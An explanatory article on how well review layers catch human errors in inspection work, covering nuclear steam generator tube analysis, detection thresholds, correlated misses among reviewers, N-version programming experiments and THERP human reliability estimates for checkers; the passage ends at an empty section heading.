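# Human error and the effectiveness of review layers in inspection and analysis

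## What a review layer is and how its performance is measured

People who inspect machine parts, read medical scans or interpret test data sometimes miss what they are looking for or report a problem that is not there. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) puts the typical error rate in visual inspection at 20 to 30%, and the lowest rate, for very simple accept-or-reject tasks, at about one in a thousand. Organisations that cannot tolerate such errors usually have someone else check the work. A review layer is a stage at which a person or system checks finished work and can correct or stop it.

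The analyst is the person or system that makes the first judgement. A miss is a real defect or error that an analyst or reviewer fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of a defect or error where there is none. An error that passes every layer is an escape.

Nuclear power plants use several kinds of review in a single process when they inspect steam generator tubes. In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core runs through thousands of thin metal tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. The tube walls are the thinnest part of the barrier that holds in the reactor's coolant, so operators check them for cracks during shutdowns. They pull a probe through each tube. A coil in the probe induces eddy currents, which are electric currents in the metal, and a crack disturbs them. The inspection produces a long trace of voltages that somebody has to read.

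Argonne National Laboratory reproduced this procedure for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), using a mock-up with 3,600 test sections of tube. NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* (2009) describes teams of five. A primary and a secondary analyst read the same data and reported separately, without talking to each other. Two resolution analysts then compared the reports. If they could not agree, the fifth member, who came from a power company, made the final call. This member also watched for excessive false alarms and re-read a sample of 40 test sections to check whether the team was missing flaws.

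If either of the first two analysts reported a flaw in a test section, the resolution analysts reviewed it and settled any disagreement. If both reported nothing, nobody looked at the section again unless it was one of the 40.

### Arrangements of review

The two opening readings are a blind parallel review. A review is blind when the reviewer has not seen the earlier result. German nuclear standards similarly require the plant owner's inspector and an authorised outside inspector to carry out manual ultrasonic tests on the most critical components independently. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, adds that the two inspectors often know each other and that both probably know what the previous inspection found, so blindness is a matter of degree. Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, report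 that at least one of the contractors that examine US plants with automated ultrasonic equipment has two analysts read all data blind as standard practice.

Software can also be a reader, and plants have used it in place of the primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both, as NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* (2016) explains. Where software replaces both, guidelines from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, call for two systems with independent algorithms. Two products from different vendors may not qualify if they detect flaws in a similar way. The public draft of EPRI's *Pressurized Water Reactor Steam Generator Examination Guidelines* (2006) has separate provisions for independent analysis teams, automated analysis, resolution and independent oversight. EPRI (2025) has since sent the regulator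 a ninth revision and asked it to withhold the document from the public.

Sequential review, in which the reviewer sees the first result, is common in industrial testing. It is cheaper than a second full reading, but its value depends heavily on what the reviewer receives. Practitioners outside the nuclear industry told Bertović that a supervisor may check an inspector's finding on site but usually checks only the reporting sheet. A reviewer who has only the sheet can question the defects listed on it but cannot find those the inspector missed.

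The same limit applies when AI screens the data first. EPRI Journal (2025) describes research in which AI makes an initial pass over large volumes of inspection data and directs analysts to the most relevant parts. If the analysts read only those parts, they will not see any flaws in the rest of the data.

Arbitration is a further judgement that settles a disagreement between two reviewers. In the tube pipeline, a reported flaw gets at least one more look, during which the team may remove a false alarm or dismiss a real crack. If both analysts report nothing, there is no further look, so arbitration can recover a flaw that one analyst missed but not one that both missed.

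Only the sampling audit can catch flaws that both analysts missed, and it catches few of them. If both analysts missed a flaw in 1% of the 3,600 sections (36 sections), a random sample of 40 would include at least one of those sections only about a third of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). If the rate were 5%, the chance would be 87%. An audit of this size is therefore more useful for noticing that a team is performing badly than for catching individual errors.

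### Search, decision and types of error

An analyst can miss a crack by not looking at the right stretch of the trace, or by looking at the signal and judging it harmless. Inspection researchers call the two steps search and decision. Detection requires both to succeed, so someone who finds 80% of the flaws during search and judges 90% of those correctly reports 72% of all the flaws. A model based on these two steps has predicted inspection performance well. See and colleagues report that, across 11 data sets, the correlations for its fit to hits and false alarms were above 0.8 in all but one case. They also identify search as the part of inspection least likely to have a high success rate.

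Medical image reading gives a rough idea of how common failed search is relative to other errors. Sanquist and Harrison cite an analysis of radiologists' errors in which 42% were perceptual misses, where the reader did not register the abnormality. The remaining 58% had other causes, such as attributing a visible finding to the wrong cause or relying too much on an earlier report. Perceptual misses are a slightly wider category than failed search, since people can look directly at something without noticing it.

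A reviewer who receives a list of marked signals can correct bad decisions about them, but finding signals that the first search missed requires going through the raw data again, which is the expensive part.

Errors also differ in how they arise. The psychologist James Reason defined human error, in the wording that Bertović adopts, as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan, as when an analyst recognises a crack but types the wrong row number for the tube. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as skipping a stretch of data after an interruption. A mistake is a fault in the plan itself, often because the person lacks some knowledge. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, analysts discounted the possibility that a crack could start on the inner surface of a certain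 tube, so they passed over one that grew for 12 years. A violation is a deliberate departure from the rules, such as a secondary analyst copying the primary analyst's report to save time.

A second reader should catch most slips, because two people are unlikely to mistype the same row. Mistakes of knowledge are harder to catch, because a colleague with the same training may well hold the same false belief. Violations, such as signing without checking, can remove a review layer even though the paperwork still shows two signatures.

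### Counting errors

The usual measures of performance all come from one table. The figures below describe an analyst who reads 1,000 items, 50 of which are defective. The number of defects is assumed for illustration. The error rates come from a 1959 study of chest X-rays, cited by Sanquist and Harrison, in which experienced radiologists missed 30% of the positive cases and wrongly flagged 2% of the negative ones.

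| | Defect present | No defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst reports a defect | 35 (hits) | 19 (false alarms) | 54 |
| Analyst reports nothing | 15 (misses) | 931 (correct rejections) | 946 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of defective items that the analyst reports, here 35 of 50, or 70%. Specificity is the share of sound items that the analyst does not report, here 931 of 950, or 98%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are defective, here 5%.

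Much confusion about error rates comes from the choice of denominator. The analyst in the table makes 34 errors in 1,000 readings, an error rate of 3.4%, but also misses 30% of the defects. Sanquist and Harrison report that later work found errors in about 3.5 to 4% of all imaging studies. That rate is not necessarily an improvement on 1959, because a rate per study is low whenever most studies contain nothing to find.

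Prevalence also affects how likely a report is to be correct. In the table, 35 of the 54 reports are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were defective, the same analyst would find 7 and raise about 20 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the reports would be correct.

The matching measure for a review layer is the catch rate, the share of errors reaching the layer that it detects. If a reviewer re-reads all 946 items on which the analyst reported nothing and finds 6 of the 15 missed defects, the catch rate for misses is 40%. The other 9 defects escape unless a later layer catches them. A reviewer who sees only the 54 reports might reject all 19 false alarms but would catch none of the misses. A single catch rate for all errors would hide this difference, so it is better to state separate rates for misses and false alarms.

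### The detection threshold

A crack in a tube produces a signal, but so do deposits, dents and electrical noise. An analyst can mistake strong noise for a crack or dismiss a shallow crack as noise, and must decide, knowingly or not, how strong a signal must be to count as a flaw. Signal detection theory, which treats inspection as telling signals from background noise, calls this the threshold or criterion. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms.

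Suppose the analyst in the table becomes less strict and now finds 45 of the 50 defects, while false alarms rise from 19 to 95. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 90%, but the analyst is no better at telling defects from noise. In the standard model, signals from noise and from defects follow two bell curves of equal width, and skill is the distance between their centres. That distance is about 2.6 standard deviations both before and after the change, so only the threshold for reporting a defect has moved.

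The move catches 10 more defects but raises 76 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. Bertović notes that a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary repair, while a missed critical defect can lead to structural failure.

With software, the threshold is a numerical setting. In tests on the Argonne mock-up, NRC found that a widely used commercial program could match or exceed human detection if its users tolerated more false calls. The industry's qualification rule also favours a low threshold. A program must show a detection probability of at least 80%, at 90% confidence, for every category of flaw. The confidence requirement guards against small samples, since even a perfect score on 11 flawed sections supports a claim of only about 80%. False calls are recorded but do not affect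 the general qualification, although a plant may consider them. A vendor can therefore pass by setting a low threshold, which leaves more false calls for people to resolve.

Human thresholds cannot be set directly, and they drift. See and colleagues note that too little time leads to missed defects and too much time to false alarms. Thresholds also depend on what comes later in the pipeline. The mock-up analysts reported doubtful signals from the first, fast probe quite freely because they relied on data from a slower rotating probe for the final decision.

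The rule for combining two readings also acts as a threshold. An organisation that follows up an item when either reader flags it will catch more defects, but also handle more false alarms, than one that requires both readers to flag it. A claim that a second reader raised sensitivity is therefore hard to assess without the specificity. To improve both at once, the organisation has to make defective items easier to distinguish from sound ones, through cleaner data, better instruments or better training.

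### Where the numbers come from

Filling in the table requires knowing which items are defective, and in the field nobody knows this. When two analysts report nothing, the tube goes back into service. If they missed a flaw, it comes to light only when the tube leaks, a later inspection finds it, or somebody re-reads the old recordings. In May 2013, a review of ultrasonic data at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina revealed a 0.26-inch flaw indication that analysts had missed the year before.

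Field data do show how often readers disagree. In the 1959 X-ray study, radiologists disagreed with each other on 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings on 20%. The NRC reported that teams inspecting a retired steam generator from the Surry plant in Virginia gave significantly different sizes for the same indications. When two readers disagree, at least one is wrong, but their agreement doesn't prove they are right, because both may have missed the same thing.

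Tests with known defects solve this problem because the correct answers are known in advance. Elen, in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, describes the same approach applied to machine-learning models in 2025: a senior inspector compared each flaw indication in the models' output with the true state of the test welds. Such tests are the best source of sensitivity and specificity, but the known answers can be inexact, and test conditions tend to be easier than real ones. At Argonne, the researchers knew where the flaws were but mostly had to estimate the depth of the cracks, with a typical error of about 15% of the wall thickness. Background noise in the mock-up was 0.3 to 0.4 volts, against roughly 0.7 in the field, and NRC warned that its detection figures might therefore be optimistic.

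Some researchers narrow that gap by testing in the workplace. See and colleagues report that a team from Sandia National Laboratories ran seven studies of airport baggage screening, with more than 1,000 security officers in all. In the later studies, the team placed simulated X-ray systems at the checkpoints to capture the noise and disorder of the real job. Another method is to add deliberate errors, called planted errors, to ordinary work. The resulting catch rate is realistic, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

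Other evidence fills in less of the table and answers different questions. Behavioural experiments vary one condition at a time, such as whether a checker knows who did the work, and can show what causes a change in performance. Operating records cover real work on a large scale, but they mostly count corrections, so a log with six corrections looks the same whether the layer received seven errors or fifteen. Investigations start from an escape and can trace how each layer failed, but they do not count the errors those layers stopped. Where data are scarce, engineers use human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for identifying human errors in a task and estimating their probability. Probability theory shows how the error rates of separate layers combine and what must be true of the reviewers for the calculation to hold, but it does not supply the rates.

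## Why stacked checks catch less than multiplication predicts

Two checks that each miss 10% of errors can together miss more than the 1% that multiplying their miss rates predicts. Manufacturers have a rule of thumb that inspecting every item once is about 87% effective and inspecting every item three times is 99.7% effective. SMT007 Magazine's *Solving for the Limits of Human Visual Inspection*, a column by the head of an X-ray equipment company, credits the rule to *Juran's Quality Handbook* but cites no trial of triple inspection. The 99.7% figure is almost exactly what multiplication gives, since one inspection misses 13% of defects and 0.13 × 0.13 × 0.13 is about 0.2%.

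Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. The second reviewer would then be just as likely to miss an error that the first reviewer missed as any other error. That is unlikely, because the errors the first reviewer misses include a disproportionate number of faint cracks and ambiguous signals, which the second reviewer will also find hard.

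### Easy and hard cases

Suppose two reviewers work blind, so that neither influences the other. For a particular defect x, let m₁(x) be the chance that the first reviewer misses it and m₂(x) the chance that the second does. The chance that both miss that defect is m₁(x) × m₂(x). To get the overall rate, average this product over all defects. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

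P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + cov(m₁(x), m₂(x))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two reviewers' overall miss rates. The covariance measures how far their miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. It is positive if the cases that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, derive the same result for pairs of computer programs. If the two reviewers find exactly the same cases hard, the covariance becomes the variance of difficulty, which is never negative. Multiplication is then correct only if every case is equally hard.

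Suppose that 90% of defects are easy, and any reviewer misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard, and any reviewer misses 60% of those. One reviewer misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 10.5% of all defects. Two reviewers both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.8%, compared with the 1.1% that multiplication predicts. The difference of 2.7 percentage points is the covariance between the two reviewers' misses.

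| Number of reviewers | Defects missed by all | Prediction by multiplication | Miss rate of the last reviewer on what the others missed | Hard cases among the escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 57% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 1.1% | 36% | 94% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.1% | 57% | 99% |

All three reviewers are equally skilled, yet the third misses more than half of the defects the first two left. A low catch rate in a late layer therefore does not prove carelessness. Getting escapes below 0.1% would take four reviewers if they were independent, but it takes ten in this example.

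The same split between easy and hard cases undermines the rule of thumb for triple inspection. If a single inspection misses 13% of defects, and 10% of defects are hard ones that inspectors miss 60% of the time, three inspections miss 2.2%, ten times as many as multiplication predicts.

Some errors may be invisible to every reviewer. If 2% of cracks leave no trace in the recording that all the analysts read, adding analysts cannot bring the share of missed cracks below 2%. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, describes the same limit in hardware, where redundancy cannot reduce the chance of failure below the chance of a single event that disables every copy.

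Average miss rates are not enough to calculate the covariance. If two reviewers each miss 10.5% of defects, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10.5%. Researchers have to measure this overlap, and the most thorough early attempts came from software engineering.

### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The teams correspond to reviewers, and the inputs correspond to the cases they review. Proponents hoped that programs written independently would fail independently, so that a few ordinary programs could make one extremely reliable system.

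Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even when a project picks its programmers at random, their programs fail independently only if practically every input is equally difficult. They defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would get it wrong. They illustrated the result with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each has a 50% chance of tails, but the chance of two tails is 26%, not the 25% that multiplication would predict, because seeing one tail makes it more likely that the 60% condition applies.

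The effect is slight for coins but can be very large for rare failures. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average on two of every 10,000 inputs, and assumed that a small share of inputs were much harder than the rest. A majority vote then needed 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, when five would have been enough if the versions failed independently. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so the figure of 17 depends on their assumption.

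The best-known data come from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated inputs and checked every output against a heavily tested reference program.

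Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so the overlap did not come from the programmers having been taught in the same place.

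One of these faults occurred in checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The programs could do this by testing whether the angle at one of the points was zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed. About half of all the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One explanation they considered is that compilers and testing remove idiosyncratic errors and leave common misconceptions, much as a first reviewer removes the easy cases.

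The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an originator of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the experiment had used casual classroom programming on a small problem, with too little testing. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed 0.07% of the time on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, although they conceded that the UCLA test inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. They also said that a later UCLA study, which found few identical faults, had never tested whether failures were independent. That study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

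Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics were right that all these programs were small and written by students, so the amount of overlap in failures may not carry over to industry. But the critics had no data showing that a stricter process makes failures independent.

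The extra programs still reduced failures substantially despite their dependence, but by far less than multiplication predicts. In the reply, Knight and Leveson give an average of about 700 failures per million inputs for a single program and 40 for a majority vote of three. Their published failure counts imply that a vote of three independent programs would have averaged about one failure per million. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. They also describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a backup version masked about 70% of the main version's failures.

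AI coding agents show a similar pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by agents from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still cut average failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues traced many of the common faults to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought that none of theirs came from the specification.

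### Reviewers who find different cases hard

The covariance can also be negative if one reviewer's hard cases are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the difficulty model to teams that deliberately write programs by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Littlewood later applied similar reasoning to hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

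Suppose two reviewers use different methods, and the 10% of defects that are hard for one are all easy for the other. If each reviewer misses 5% of easy defects and 60% of hard ones, each misses 10.5% overall. Together they miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.8%, which is less than the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

Assuming such a favourable pattern requires evidence. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way at the time to justify claiming negative covariance in a real application. They expected two different methods to share some difficulties, but fewer than two uses of the same method would. For similar reasons, they support having people with different expertise review a project's requirements.

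A second reviewer who works differently from the first can still catch less than one who shares the first's blind spots, if the different reviewer misses too much overall. In the earlier example, a second reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the first's, but who misses 40% of all errors, would bring joint misses to 4.2%, compared with 3.8% for a second reviewer of the original kind with all the same blind spots.

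It takes a lot of data to prove that a pair of reviewers is very reliable. By the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues use for software, 99% confidence that the pair jointly misses fewer than one defect in 1,000 requires about 4,600 known defects with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

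### Rules for combining judgements

So far we have assumed that an error escapes only if every reviewer misses it. This is true when any reviewer can raise the alarm, as in the reactor protection systems that Littlewood and colleagues discuss, where either of two channels can order a shutdown. This rule also produces more false alarms.

Sound items also vary in difficulty, because some of them look defective. Suppose that reviewers wrongly flag 1% of the 95% of sound items that are plainly sound, and 40% of the 5% that look defective. The table combines these invented rates with the miss rates used earlier. As in the previous section's example, 50 of every 1,000 items are defective.

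| Rule | Defects missed | Sound items flagged | Readings per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10.5% | 3.0% | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, either can flag | 3.8% | 5.1% | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, both must flag | 17.2% | 0.8% | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, a similar third settles disagreements | 7.1% | 1.8% | 2,047 |
| Two reviewers, a perfect arbiter settles disagreements | 3.8% | 0.8% | 2,047 |

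Requiring reviewers to agree removes most false alarms but leads to more missed defects than using a single reviewer. An organisation can adopt this rule unintentionally if a second reviewer checks only the items the first one flagged and can dismiss them, because both must then judge an item defective. Each further layer that can dismiss findings will reduce false alarms and add misses.

Arbitration improves on the single reviewer in both respects and adds little work beyond the second reading, because the two reviewers disagree on only 47 items in 1,000. An arbiter who is no better than the two reviewers will often side with the one who missed a hard defect, and this accounts for nearly half of the misses in the fourth row. Giving the arbiter better data or more time would move the result towards the last row, where the only misses are those that both reviewers made.

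An arbiter of the same skill has the same effect as a majority vote of three, and larger majorities do not necessarily help. In this example, a majority of five misses 6.9% of defects and a majority of seven misses 7.1%. As the panel grows, the miss rate approaches 10%, because most reviewers miss each hard defect and a large panel will almost always miss it too. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software. In one of their examples, seven versions were best, and adding more made the system worse, though still better than a single version.

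Disagreement can trigger a safe default, when there is one, without an arbiter. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. The equivalent in inspection is to repair or replace any part the readers disagree about. This catches as many defects as letting either reader flag a part and produces the same false alarms, but those false alarms now lead directly to unnecessary repairs.

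### Redundancy in organisations

This debate also exists in public administration. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended the overlap that reformers usually want to cut. He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft, and he credited redundancy with making the airliner both reliable and adaptable. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau argued that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its errors. He thought that managers who streamline too early act as if they know things they do not, and that the savings are false.

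This argument holds even if the reviewers' errors are not independent. Two reviewers with the same blind spots will still sometimes disagree, as they do on 13% of the defects in the example above. With only one reviewer, there would be no sign of a problem in those cases.

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that adding guards at US nuclear sites, as many experts urged after the attacks of 11 September 2001, can increase the risks the guards are meant to reduce, for three reasons. An added part can cause a failure that defeats the others, as when a new guard is working with the attackers. People may shirk when they know that others are covering the same duty. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms.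 A simulation can show that these mechanisms can cancel the benefit of extra guards, but not how often they do so at real sites.

The difficulty model leaves out shirking, because it assumes that a reviewer's miss rates stay the same when a colleague joins. An inspector who knows that someone else will look may try less hard, whereas a pump works the same way whether or not there is a spare. Bertović therefore warns that human redundancy can backfire if an organisation ignores how the people involved affect each other. Experiments on checkers' effort have had mixed results, but a second reviewer can help even if both reviewers try less hard. Suppose that having a partner raised each reviewer's miss rate in the example from 5% to 10% for easy defects and from 60% to 80% for hard ones. If either could flag a defect, the pair would still miss only 7.3% of defects, compared with 10.5% for one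 diligent reviewer. The second reviewer would do net harm only if the individual miss rates rose much further, for example to 20% and 90%, at which the pair would miss 11.7%.

A new reviewer can more easily do harm if they can overrule the first. They might dismiss a genuine finding or wrongly change an accurate report, introducing errors that a single analyst would not have made, even if both people work as hard as before.

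## How human reliability analysis estimates the chance that a checker fails

Most organisations have never measured how far their reviewers' misses overlap. Engineers who need a figure anyway, usually for a nuclear plant's risk assessment, use human reliability analysis (HRA). A risk assessment lists the sequences of events that could damage the reactor and estimates the probability of each. Engineers can take failure rates for pumps and valves from tests and service records, but for people they use the human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *P-203*, a training course for NRC staff, cite estimates that human error was a root cause of 65 to 85% of incidents in the commercial nuclear industry, so a risk assessment that ignored people would omit a major source of incidents.

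The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories worked on the assembly of nuclear weapons before they applied THERP to reactors. Swain and Guttmann (1980) explained the method and supplied tables of error probabilities in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final edition followed in 1983. Bell and Swain (1983) turned the handbook into a detailed procedure in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*.

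### The steps of an analysis

The assessor first breaks the job into steps and identifies what could go wrong at each one. A person might skip a step, do it wrongly, do it out of order or at the wrong time, or do something the job does not call for. Each possible error gets a basic HEP, the chance of that error if nothing else in the job affected it. Swain and Guttmann's general figure is 0.003, both for skipping a step and for doing it wrongly.

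The assessor then adjusts the basic figure for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, training or the quality of the written instructions. For example, maintenance staff normally hang a tag on any valve they have moved from its usual position. If a plant uses no tags, Swain and Guttmann multiply the relevant error probabilities by 10, up to a maximum of 0.5.

The assessor makes two more adjustments for how the steps affect each other. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. Recovery is anything that catches an error before it does harm, such as an alarm or a checker. The assessor then builds an event tree, in which each step splits into a success branch and a failure branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives its probability, and adding up the probabilities of the paths that end in failure gives the overall probability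 of failure.

In one of the handbook's examples, a technician sets up test equipment and uses it to calibrate three instruments. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of a faulty set-up at 1%, which would make all three calibrations wrong. They assumed that half of the faulty set-ups cause a small error and half a large one.

If the error is small, the technician adjusts the first instrument without suspecting anything. When the second also needs adjusting, there is a 90% chance that the technician becomes suspicious and finds the fault. A technician who is not suspicious by then will adjust the third as well. The probability of this path is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.0005. If the error is large, the chance of not becoming suspicious is 10% at the first instrument and 1% at the second, so the probability is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.000005. The two probabilities add up to about 1 in 2,000,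 nearly all of it from small errors. The two writers based every number in the tree on their own judgement.

### Probabilities for checkers

THERP treats a checker as a way to recover from errors that can itself fail. Swain and Guttmann estimated the chance of failure for different kinds of check as follows.

| Kind of check | Chance that the checker misses an error |
|---|---|
| Hands-on check that involves taking measurements | 0.01 |
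| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written material | 0.20 |
| Second checker of a routine task | 0.50 |
| Colleague who reads out the instructions and also checks the work | 0.50 |

They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants. They took the 10% figure from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US risk assessment, and kept it because they had found no reason to change it. They halved it for one-off checks, since an unusual request tends to make people more alert, and doubled it for routine checks without written material. They also gave a range of 5 to 50% around the 10% figure.

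These figures are probably too optimistic for people who read inspection data. Swain and Guttmann extrapolated partly from studies of industrial inspectors, who found between 30 and 90% of defects. The inspectors did worst when defects were rare, when the work was passive and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. All three conditions apply to an analyst reading steam generator data. Swain and Guttmann argued that checkers in a plant usually have a more active job and know exactly what to look for. They also restricted the table to things a checker can observe directly, without interpretation, such as whether a valve is open. This excludes deciding whether a faint signal is a crack, which requires interpretation.

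The table's figures also apply only if the check takes place. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and then watch the meter while an assembler tightened it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. An assessor who credited this inspector with catching 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of 10. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, describe something similar at a British nuclear operator that their consultancy advised, where two-person checks had become a habit and staff relied on somebody else to spot errors. They found no evidence on how well the nuclear industry's standard forms of checking achieve the reliability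 that plants need.

Swain and Guttmann were not worried that operators would try less hard if they knew someone would check their work. If the checker misses 10% of errors, an operator would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit of the check. Their confidence is less justified when the checker is a colleague who reads out the instructions and misses half the errors, because the operator would only have to make twice as many to cancel the benefit.

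Swain and Guttmann gave no credit for a third checker on a routine task, and little or none for people who check their own work. They cite an experiment with electronics inspectors in which the first inspection found 45% of the defects and the next two each found about another 15% of the total. The second inspection therefore caught only about a quarter of the defects the first had missed. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. Swain and Guttmann expected real checkers to do worse, because the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge.

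Simulator records support their caution about informal checking. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports on licensed Korean crews who trained in simulated digital control rooms. The crews made 251 errors and corrected 65, so 74% went uncorrected. The uncorrected share ranged from 44% for errors in gathering information to 87% for errors in operating the controls, excluding a single uncorrected error in interpreting the state of the plant. The crew members had their own jobs to do and nobody had assigned them to check every action, so the results are not a fair test of the 10% figure, but they do show that having colleagues in the room is a poor substitute for a check.

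People working alone did worse still. In Park and colleagues' experiments with simplified simulators, students corrected 6 of their 150 errors, and professional operators corrected 15 of their 79.

### Five levels of dependence

Suppose analysts make 1,000 errors and two checkers examine all the work, one after the other. Each checker alone would miss 10% of the errors. The first misses 100, and how many of those the second also misses depends on the second checker's conditional miss rate, which is the chance of missing an error that the first checker missed.

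THERP offers five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. In the table, k is the second checker's basic miss rate, here 0.10.

| Level of dependence | Conditional miss rate | Value when k = 0.10 | Escapes per 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 23 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

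Each result is a weighted average of k and 1. The weight on 1 is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. A better second checker therefore makes little difference when dependence is high. Halving the second checker's own miss rate from 10% to 5% would reduce the escapes from 55 to 52.5. Lowering the dependence from high to low instead would reduce them to 14.5.

The assessor has to choose the level of dependence by judgement. According to Swain and Guttmann, dependence increases when two tasks are close together in time or space, when they belong to the same system, and when the people doing them are similar in status, training and responsibility. An assessor unsure between two levels should choose the higher.

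Checking one's own tax return illustrates how to choose the level of dependence between the original work and the check. If someone adds up a column of figures in the same order both times, dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes it low, although a badly written 3 might still look like an 8 both times. If the person waits a day and starts again without looking at the earlier work, arithmetic errors become practically independent, but someone who misreads an ambiguous instruction on Monday will probably misread it again on Tuesday. The best level therefore depends on the kind of error, and a single figure for a pair of checkers can overstate dependence for slips and understate it for misunderstandings.

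The guidelines cover people and tasks but not how hard the error itself is to see. In the earlier example of easy and hard defects, the reviewers had no influence on each other, yet the second missed 36% of the defects the first had missed. That corresponds to a weight of 29%, between moderate and high dependence. The third reviewer missed 57% of what remained, which is slightly worse than high dependence. THERP cannot reproduce this increase if the assessor uses the same dependence level throughout, because its equations account only for the immediately preceding task. Giving no credit for a third checker is a crude way to compensate.

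### Where the weights came from

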